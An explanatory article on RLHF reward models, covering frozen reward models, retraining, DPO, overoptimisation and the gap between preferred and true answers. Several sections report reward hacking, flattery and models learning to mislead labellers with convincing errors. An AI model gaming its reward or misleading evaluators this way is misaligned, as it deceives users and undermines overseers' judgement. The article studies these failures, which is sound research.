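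Personal reward models need data about each user. The one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a user's stored memories, drawn partly from their ChatGPT history. It predicted 72.8% of people's clear preferences, compared with an average of 58.8% for ordinary reward models given the same memories. Users give up privacy to provide this data, and they don't always prefer answers that use it. When a chatbot used their memories in the ordinary way, participants preferred its answer 39% of the time and an answer written without the memories 42% of the time.

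Personal reward models also leave out the preferences of everyone except the user. A model fitted to someone who enjoys jokes about an ethnic minority will give those jokes high scores. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of labellers from that group should perhaps count for more.

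## What is fixed once the reward model is trained

However a developer handles disagreement among labellers, the result is fixed once the reward model finishes training. Researchers often call such a model "frozen", which can refer to its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), the answers it learned from, or the period when people judged those answers.

In step 3 of InstructGPT, training updates the policy's weights but not the reward model's, so if the whale story scores −0.8 in the first round, it still scores −0.8 in the last.

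The set of answers that the labellers ranked is fixed, and earlier models wrote all of them. If the policy starts explaining in rhyming couplets why the sea is salty, the reward model will still score the poem, even though no labeller compared a poem with a plain explanation.

A trained reward model reflects the labellers, their instructions and what they knew during the months of labelling. A labeller in 2021 comparing two answers to "Who is the British monarch?" would have correctly ranked "Queen Elizabeth II" above "King Charles III". The Queen died in September 2022, but a reward model trained on that comparison would still give her name the higher score. GPT-3's training text also predated her death, so a reward model built on GPT-3 could not have learned the new answer from that text either.

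Updating the weights doesn't help with the question about the monarch unless someone supplies a newer judgement. New comparisons from the same team might cover the poem but still reflect the same tastes.

### How the score took the labellers' place

OpenAI used its 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted labellers' choices better, but Ouyang and colleagues found its training less stable, and it would have needed far more computing. In early experiments, the smaller reward model led to equally strong policies. Using the same reward model for every policy also made it easier to see how much a policy's size mattered.

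OpenAI also used the score to make other choices:

- **Supervised models.** These models had learned only from labellers' example answers. After one pass through the examples they began to predict unseen examples less well, which is usually a reason to stop. But further passes raised both the reward model's score and human ratings, so OpenAI ran 16 passes and picked the final versions by score.
- **Rival models.** OpenAI trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, and kept the highest-scoring version of each. The FLAN model's score levelled off after 400,000 examples, from which the researchers concluded that longer training was unlikely to improve human ratings.
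- **The prompt for GPT-3.** Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before a customer's request. Each entered two candidates, and the winner was the one that gave GPT-3's answers the highest score.

These choices made the score a general measure of quality within the project. Labellers judged the finished models only after the researchers had used the score to choose which versions to compare. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time, and also preferred it to GPT-3 with worked examples, but the score had helped the researchers select both of these opponents. The researchers also used the score to pick the largest supervised model, which was the common opponent in most of the evaluations.

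This was reasonable, because asking people to compare every candidate would have been slow, and Ouyang and colleagues found that the score predicted human preferences better than the usual measure of fit to the example answers. It also gave the rivals a fair chance, since OpenAI picked the versions its labellers were expected to like best. But any error in the score affected all these decisions in the same direction. If it undervalued short answers, OpenAI would have discarded the versions and prompts that produced them before any labeller could disagree.

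### When the policy's answers change

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. Step 3 changes the policy, so the policy's answers gradually become less like the reward model's training answers, which researchers call distribution shift. The score then becomes an extrapolation from judgements of a different kind of answer.

An invented case shows why more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose 95% of people prefer a 100-word answer to a 50-word one, and 95% prefer it to a 250-word one. All the training comparisons are between answers of 50 and 100 words, and the reward model can only add a fixed amount to the score for each extra word. It learns to add 3 points for every 50 words, which matches the labellers' 95% preference. It then scores a 250-word answer 9 points above a 100-word one and predicts that practically everyone would choose it, when only 5%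 would. A million more comparisons between 50 and 100 words would leave this prediction unchanged.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that a reward model that cannot match people's preferences exactly will fit them best where its comparisons are concentrated. Once the policy produces different answers, a different reward model would fit better. Even unlimited comparisons and unlimited policy training may therefore fail to produce the best policy. OpenAI's KL penalty limits how far the answers can move but adds no information about the new answers.

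The conversation before an answer can also differ between training and testing. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward model's scores considerably overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer the trained policies. During training, each policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation produced by other models, but in the crowdworkers' tests it wrote every reply. This difference explained a significant part of the overestimate.

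A fixed reward doesn't always fail in this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model using the judgements of another model, which estimated the probability that each answer was correct. It then checked all 25,600 answers from a training run against an answer key that the judge had not seen. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, so the policy never learned to get more reward than its accuracy justified. However, the run was short, and every question had a correct answer. The same check on the best explanation for a seven-year-old would require asking more people.

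### Collecting new comparisons

The usual remedy is to have people compare the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and then train the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues noted that OpenAI could repeat this cycle continuously, but only a minority of their comparisons came from policies already trained against a reward model.

Anthropic repeated the cycle roughly once a week for about five weeks in its 2022 project. It already had 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness from its initial model, and 52,000 from a version that wrote several answers and showed the one that an early reward model scored highest. The weekly policies added another 22,000. Each time, the researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy. This kind of training makes a policy's answers more alike, so they gave crowdworkers several policies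 at once to keep some variety.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these had also learned from about 20% more data and with better settings. To control for this, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using the 44,000 original comparisons and another using the same number, drawn equally from the three sources. With all other settings identical, crowdworkers still clearly preferred the policy trained using the mixture.

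This is good evidence that newer comparisons helped, though perhaps not only because the answers were fresher. The group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved, so the later comparisons may have been better partly because better workers made them.

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, in weekly batches, for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of the chat model trained with human feedback. Before each new round, Meta gathered comparisons of answers from the latest models, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them. Like OpenAI, Meta used the latest reward model's score to choose among candidate models. It later had human judges evaluate the major versions, and it also compared the score with one from a second reward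 model trained on public data. The two scores had not diverged, which the researchers thought might be due to the regular updates.

Unlike Anthropic, Meta did not compare older and newer data in equal amounts. Its reward models improved as the data became both newer and more plentiful, so the benefit of newer data alone is unknown. The third version of its chat model learned only from answers written by the second, and this made it worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best answers from all earlier versions, which it said dealt with the problem.

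*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, calls repeated collection and retraining effective but expensive and time-consuming.

### What developers have done since 2025

Meta has published unusually detailed figures for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and the researchers added each new batch of choices to the training data for the next reward model. They then tested each reward model on every batch, including later ones:

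| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing in under a month. When annotators chatted with the characters instead of reading finished conversations, its accuracy fell from 61% on its own batch to 50–51% on later batches.

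The September model did about as well on December's choices as on October's, though, so the table doesn't show accuracy falling gradually over time. The model predicted choices like those in its own batch but did poorly on all the others, which suggests that the batches differed in some way besides their dates. The annotation guidelines had barely changed, and people's tastes are unlikely to have changed so much in 25 days. Differences in the conversations and in the models writing the replies are more likely causes.

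Nie and colleagues also tested the effect of newer prompts by training two copies of the same model, one on prompts from users of the latest version and the other on prompts from users of older versions. In a live test, the copy trained on the newer prompts produced 10.6% more engagement among chatbot users. Engagement isn't the same as answer quality, so these results may not carry over to an assistant that answers factual questions.

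Other developers reuse existing reward models and prompts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses a public reward model and collects no new human comparisons for it. The recipe takes its prompts from Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset. The researchers also considered newer prompts from the HelpSteer3 dataset, but the reward model had trouble judging answers to them consistently. The policy writes new answers throughout training, but the reward model scores them based on older preferences from people another team chose.

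Some researchers update the reward model without asking people again. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), the reward model learns from pairs of answers that the policy wrote before and after an update. Training on these pairs alone made the reward model slightly worse, so the researchers added comparisons labelled by the original reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes, as a baseline, a simpler method that adjusts the reward model's final layer in every round using scores it gave earlier in that round. Both methods change the weights using newer answers, but no labeller gives a new opinion, so the updated reward model could still prefer "Queen Elizabeth II".

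### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model. It replaces the two scores in the reward model's loss with quantities calculated from the policy:

`loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ] )`

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy generates answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training, generates it. As before, y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected answers. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

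DPO avoids errors that a separate reward model might make when scoring new answers, but it still depends on the dataset. Training on the 2021 comparison about the British monarch directly makes "Queen Elizabeth II" more likely. DPO also collects no new human judgments on anything the policy has begun to write since the labelling. If the policy starts producing rhymes about the sea, a dataset without poems cannot show whether people like them.

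*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the performance of methods like DPO varies with how much the dataset's answers differ from those of the model being trained. To give every method its best chance, the researchers also tried replacing the dataset's answers with ones the model had written itself. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, to judge the new answers.

Online DPO goes further by repeatedly sampling new pairs of answers from the current policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses it to study how well reward models perform as the policy changes. The reference judge in that study is itself a frozen model, trained on preferences that the researchers inferred from Reddit votes. Nie and colleagues use ordinary DPO only as a quick patch for urgent safety and style problems, and rely on training on the policy's own answers for the main improvement.

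### Do people's preferences change?

New answers and new facts are clear reasons to collect fresh comparisons. There is little evidence on whether people's preferences about answers also change over time or as they get used to AI.

The most direct evidence is the rise in "both are bad" votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu found on Chatbot Arena. Visitors' standards may have risen, but the votes don't show that visitors changed their minds about which answers are better.

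Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers' preferences between some of the models had weakened since an earlier experiment. They thought the main cause was a change in how the models generated text. They also suggested that workers might have come to expect more after using better models, though the workforce had changed too.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how people's choices change over time by asking 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the cases came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice in 6–20% of the repeats, depending on the case, and more often when the choice was difficult.

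The researchers also trained a model on each person's choices in one session and tested it on later sessions. For the 153 least consistent people, predictions became significantly worse over time in three of four tests. The effect was smaller for everyone else. Some participants seemed to settle on the factors they cared about most, which could reflect either careful thought or fatigue. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer would want to follow changes that come from careful thought and ignore those that come from fatigue, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

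Choosing who gets a kidney is very different from choosing between two explanations of the sea, and two weeks is a short time. A better test would have the same people judge the same AI answers a year apart, and repeat some judgments on the same day to measure ordinary inconsistency.

### The case for a fixed target

If preferences change slowly, keeping the reward model fixed does little harm and has several advantages, such as making experiments easier to reproduce. If OpenAI had retrained its reward model between the 1.3-billion and 175-billion-parameter policies, a difference between the policies could have come from their sizes or from the new reward model.

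Outsiders can also audit a fixed model. Christian and colleagues could discover which one-word answers ten reward models preferred because the models did not change during testing. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends recording each version of a reward model along with its rubrics, thresholds and other settings, which makes later audits easier. It also advises developers to watch for answers that score unusually high but have little independent support, since a fixed reward model can still become a poor measure of answer quality.

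A fixed reward model also does not change when a chatbot changes what its users prefer. If a chatbot flatters people until they expect it, a reward model retrained on their choices will score flattery higher, and the next policy will flatter them more. Keeping the reward model fixed matters most when a company measures success by how much people use its product. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a customer might want a model that maximizes the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want.

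Retraining lets developers correct mistakes. When one version of Meta's chatbots used too many emojis, Nie and colleagues changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of data, and later versions used fewer. But each correction is also a new decision about what counts as a good answer, and users may not know about it.

Developers can get many of the benefits of both approaches by keeping each reward model fixed while a policy trains, replacing it between rounds and saving the old versions. Scoring the same answers with the old and new models then shows what has changed. A higher score for "King Charles III" would be a correction, but developers would need to find out why the new model scored flattery higher if it did.

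## What happens when a model is trained to raise a fixed score

Training against a fixed reward model makes high-scoring answers more likely, and at first people usually like the answers better. Past some point, the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

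This can happen even with a good reward model. The reward model may predict labellers' choices well on ordinary answers, but training favours high-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates.

### Selecting for luck

In the simplest case, the score of an answer is its true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality. If both follow a normal distribution, the quality to expect from an answer with a given score is

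`expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)`

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is 1/2, so half of any apparent gain is real.

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers about the salty sea, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer will score about 3.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 above average, because error accounts for the rest of its score. With 10,000 answers, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The gain in quality is always half the gain in score, but it keeps growing as the model writes more answers.

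Errors that are occasionally enormous do more damage. With enough answers to choose from, the highest-scoring one will have an enormous error and ordinary quality, so the gain in quality shrinks back towards zero. But a better answer is still at least as likely to score highest as a worse one, so the highest-scoring answer can't be worse on average than one picked at random. If quality falls below where it started, the errors must be related to what the answers are like.

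For example, a reward model trained on short answers can overrate very long ones. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

### Summaries that people stopped preferring

Stiennon and colleagues tested overoptimisation with human judges. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model but varying the strength of the KL penalty. A weaker penalty let a policy move further from the starting model. Penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the ones the original posters had written.

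Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation. As optimisation increased, their preference fell further below the reward model's prediction, until they liked the summaries less as the predicted reward rose. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. Quality plausibly peaks there because a reward model has few examples to learn from above that level.

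Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. In an example on OpenAI's website, a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The overoptimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends in swearing. The researchers noted that such summaries still gave the rough gist of the post. Their final policies, trained against a later reward model, had KL divergences of 14 and 18.

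Optimising for ROUGE, an older metric that measures word overlap, also eventually made summaries worse. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

Some errors in the final reward models were easy to find. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time. Roughly two-thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, where people often do want advice, so the question may have been a sign of a good summary in most of the training data. A policy can raise its score by adding the question to every summary.

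### A formula for the rise and fall

Tracing such a curve precisely would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised answers against each proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

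They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so no training is necessary. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, as in InstructGPT, but without a KL penalty in most runs. They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a formula to each method:

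`best-of-n:               gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)`

`reinforcement learning:  gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)`

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

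| Distance d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and falls to zero at twice that distance, so choosing from 22,000 answers gives no better result than choosing from six.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Picking the best of 60,000 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10, so the last row of the table is beyond anything they tested.

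In the formula for reinforcement learning, log d grows more slowly than d, so the decline is gentler. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence to reach the same proxy score. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of against distance, the two methods looked much more alike.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that random error mainly lowers α, and that β mostly reflects the proxy's errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

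Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Researchers have since found a similar rise and fall in methods like DPO.

### What the gold standard leaves out

The gold score is itself the output of a reward model, so the experiment measures distance from a model of the preferences of InstructGPT's contractors, not from their actual preferences or from answer quality.

A riddle that Gao and colleagues used as an example makes the difference visible: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked these answers:

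| Answers to choose from | Proxy's pick | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado is a clear case of overoptimisation, with a high proxy score and a low gold score. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so picking the pothole counts as an improvement in this experiment.

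Any bias in the gold model has the same effect. If it overrates hedged answers, as OpenAI's researchers suspected, a proxy that learns to overrate them too will look accurate, and training the policy to hedge will raise both scores. Answer quality could therefore peak before the gold score does.

Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They add that the gold model and the proxies may make similar mistakes, since all are built on GPT-3. The gold model also never contradicted itself, whereas labellers often disagree. The experiment is still good evidence that a proxy can fail under optimisation even when its training labels are consistent.

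### What ten times as many comparisons would buy

Gao and colleagues found that a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than guessing. Beyond that point, more data helped. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a lot, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. They did not have a simple formula for how the amount of data affected the results.

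Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

`largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to √( min(log M, K) )`

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. K is the KL budget, or how far the policy may move from the starting model. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

If the quality of each answer is a random draw from a normal distribution, the best of n answers is better than average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, which grows very slowly with n. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data give no reason to prefer any others, so a policy can learn at most which of those 2M answers is best. A KL budget of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers.

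Going from 100,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the limit set by the data by

`√( log 1,000,000 / log 100,000 ) = √( 13.8 / 11.5 ) = 1.095`

or about 10%. Doubling it would take 10^20 comparisons. The full version of the formula also allows for the fact that only some answers are relevant to a given prompt. If 1% are, the tenfold increase in data is worth about 15% instead.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with different values of n, and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy.

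For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern held for the larger proxies, a mathematical approximation of KL-penalised training, and noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference.

The results are stronger evidence against fast growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as its square root (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. If log M is right, ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by 20% rather than 10%. The researchers also picked the best n using the gold score, which a real developer doesn't have. They say human preferences and actual policy training still need to be tested.

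The formula suggests that developers should increase K in step with log M. A smaller K wastes some of what the reward model learned from the labellers, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. But the formula doesn't give an exact value for K. The gains were still growing at 300,000 comparisons, where log M is 12.6, even though choosing from 8,192 answers gives a KL divergence of only 8. The useful K therefore seems to be log M minus some unknown amount that depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others.

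### Stopping early and the KL penalty

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls, but the score keeps rising past that point, so developers need another signal, such as asking people to compare answers from several stages of training. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so a developer might be able to find the stopping point with less compute by using a small policy, though two sizes are not much evidence.

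Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. It made the gold score settle sooner, but that score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Lambert writes, by contrast, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, though training may take more steps to get there. The disagreement may be due to different settings, and a developer would have to test the penalty in their own training setup.

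A KL penalty also applies to useful and useless changes alike. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a rule for calculating the divergence when a policy writes only answers of a certain kind and otherwise behaves like the starting model. The KL divergence is then the negative natural logarithm of how often the starting model wrote such answers. If the starting model opened 2% of its answers with "Great question!" and the policy always does, the KL divergence is 3.9, about the same as from picking the best of 150 answers, even though the policy's answers are no better.

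A serious change in behavior can also add very little to the KL divergence. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand the policy always recommends a dangerous dose, where the starting model did so one time in a million. Averaged over all prompts, the KL divergence is only 0.014.

### Larger reward models and ensembles

Larger reward models are more accurate on average. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. The 6.7-billion-parameter model also preferred summaries with "What should I do?" much less often than the smaller model did, choosing the version without it about three-quarters of the time. But when given a post's title and the same title written twice, the larger model preferred the single title only 58% of the time, compared with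 85% for the smaller one.

An ensemble is a group of reward models, usually trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. If the policy starts answering a question about the sea in rhyming couplets, five reward models might score the answer 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.6. Such disagreement suggests that the models are extrapolating. A developer can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement, so that the policy gains little from answers that only some of the models score highly.

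The 2023 paper *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported that ensembles help. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward hacking is a broader term for raising a score without doing what its designers wanted. Aouad and colleagues' review of research up to 2025 also credits ensembles and other cautious ways of scoring with reducing the harm.

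*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward both where an ensemble of reward models disagrees and where annotators disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, but the annotators were also simulated, and the results are weak evidence about language models. The method also assumes that the reward is most wrong where the models or the annotators are most uncertain. If five reward models have all learned from the same annotators that cautious answers are better, they will agree, and their scores will give no sign of a problem.

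### Errors that more data would repeat

Whether more comparisons from the same labellers would help depends on where the reward model's error comes from:

| Source of error | Example | Effect of more comparisons from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | a labeller clicked the wrong answer | the error averages out |
| Missing kinds of answer | no labeller has compared a poem about the sea with plain prose | they fix it only if they include such answers |
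| Shared taste | most of the pool dislikes friendly openings, but most users like them | the reward model learns the taste more precisely |
| Instructions | labellers put helpfulness before truth when ranking the elderberry label | the reward model learns the rule more precisely |
| Mistakes labellers can't see | a wrong drug dose in a confident answer | the error stays |

Retraining on the policy's new answers addresses the problem in the second row. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that this retraining also raises the peak. It doesn't address the problems in the last three rows if the same people judge the new answers under the same instructions.

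Suppose the variance of the score has three independent parts: 1 from true quality, 0.5 from tastes that the labellers share but users don't, and 0.5 from chance. The formula for luck then implies that half of any gain in score is real. Unlimited comparisons would remove the chance part, but would raise the real share only to 1/1.5, or 67%. Researchers who used labeller preferences as the gold standard would count the labellers' shared tastes as quality, and would conclude that 75% of the original gain was real.

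A common check for overoptimisation has the same limitation. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how Anthropic split its comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. Anthropic then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's answers with both. If only the first model's score rises, the policy is exploiting errors specific to that model. But both halves came from the same crowdworkers, so a policy that exploits a taste they share will raise both scores.

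## How a preferred answer differs from a true one

More comparisons from the same labellers can't correct a mistake that none of them notices, such as a wrong drug dose in a confident answer. Training may also make such mistakes harder to notice, because it rewards the policy for producing answers like the ones people chose, whether or not those were right.

### Correctness, approval and reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities:

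| Quantity | Meaning | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | whether the answer is right | experts with unlimited time, an answer key or a full set of tests |
| Approval | whether a person judges the answer to be right | people with limited time |
| Trained reward | a cheap imitation of people's judgements | a reward model fitted to comparisons |

Training directly raises only the reward model's score. If the score rises but human approval doesn't, developers can find out by asking people, who will notice a summary that ends in swearing. But people may be swayed by the same features that raise the score. Their approval then rises too, and a test with human judges shows an improvement even if the answers aren't correct more often.

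Correctness is only part of answer quality. A bedtime story about a frog has no right answer, and an explanation of why the sea is salty can be correct but useless to a seven-year-old.

### Errors that labellers can't see

The argument that reward models can't learn to penalise hidden errors has three steps:

1. Training fits a reward model to labellers' choices and uses no other record of which answers are true.
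2. Where labellers can't tell a true answer from a false one, their choices don't depend on which is true.
3. In those cases, the choices therefore give training no reason to score the true answer higher.

The choices will still depend on something, such as tone. Suppose two answers recommend different doses of a child's medicine. The wrong answer states its dose flatly, while the right one adds a caution. Labellers who notice the error choose the right answer, and 70% of the others choose the flat one. If q is the share who notice, then

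`share choosing the right answer = q + (1 − q) × 0.3`

| Labellers who notice the error | Share choosing the right answer | Best-fitting score difference, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | −0.85 |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 93% | 2.59 |

The wrong answer gets the higher score unless at least 29% of labellers notice the error.

The second step of the argument is often only partly true. If labellers pick the true answer slightly more often than chance, and true and false answers sound equally confident, random mistakes average out over many comparisons and the true answers score higher. The problem is most serious when almost nobody can see the error, or when people like the style of the wrong answers.

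People often disagree about whether an answer is correct. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined a public dataset in which several people rated the same answers from 0 to 4. Their ratings for correctness differed by at least two points on 42% of the answers, almost as often as their ratings for helpfulness (43%). Different tastes can explain disagreement about helpfulness, but when one person calls an answer correct and another calls it badly wrong, at least one of them is probably mistaken.

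One objection to the argument is that a reward model might learn from labellers' choices to score answers by whether they are true, even answers about doses that no labeller could check. The model starts out as a language model, which may already have learned a great deal about medicine, and labellers generally choose true answers when they can check them.

But the same choices also fit a rule that scores answers by whether a labeller would believe them. The two rules make the same predictions wherever labellers can spot the errors. Where labellers choose convincing mistakes, the rule about belief predicts their choices better, so every such comparison pushes training towards it. OpenAI told labellers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, which probably removed some of these comparisons but wouldn't have removed those in which a labeller confidently believed something false.

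InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its training data contained little of either and labellers rarely judged such tasks. Ouyang and colleagues cite this as a sign that people may not have to supervise every kind of task. However, they note that in one of their examples, InstructGPT's explanation of what a list in a piece of code was for "isn't quite correct". The model had learned to give an explanation where GPT-3 had produced multiple-choice options, but that is easier than learning to give a correct one.

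### InstructGPT became more truthful

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that invite answers based on common misconceptions. On these questions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Some of the questions were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, but most of the improvement remained on the others.

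InstructGPT also invented facts less often than GPT-3 in closed-domain tasks, where the answer should contain only information from a text in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues report rates of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3.

When OpenAI announced the models, it also published results for a version trained only to imitate labellers' example answers. OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT differ slightly from the paper's:

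| Model | TruthfulQA score | Answers with invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.224 | 41.4% |
| Trained on example answers only | 0.206 | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 0.413 | 17.2% |

The two improvements seem to come from different steps. Training on example answers alone didn't raise the TruthfulQA score, so the later training against the reward model probably did. But training on the examples accounts for the whole drop in invented facts, and the later training reversed part of it. This may be because the model trained only on examples wrote shorter answers, which have less room for invention. OpenAI's decision to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data may also have contributed. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

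The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, was an exception. In automatic scoring on TruthfulQA, 29.7% of its answers were true, against 31.2% for a GPT-3 of the same size. A version without the ordinary next-token training that OpenAI mixed into step 3 reached 54.6%, which suggests that this added training, not the reward model, caused the poor result.

A model can also score well on truth by saying very little. When the researchers prompted models to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, 93% of one 6-billion-parameter policy's answers were true, but only 19% were both true and informative. The researchers therefore reported both measures.

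The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that reward models generalise beyond what labellers check, since the labellers had not worked on the test questions. But anyone can look up the answer to a question like whether coughing stops a heart attack, so the result is weaker evidence about errors that even a careful labeller would miss.

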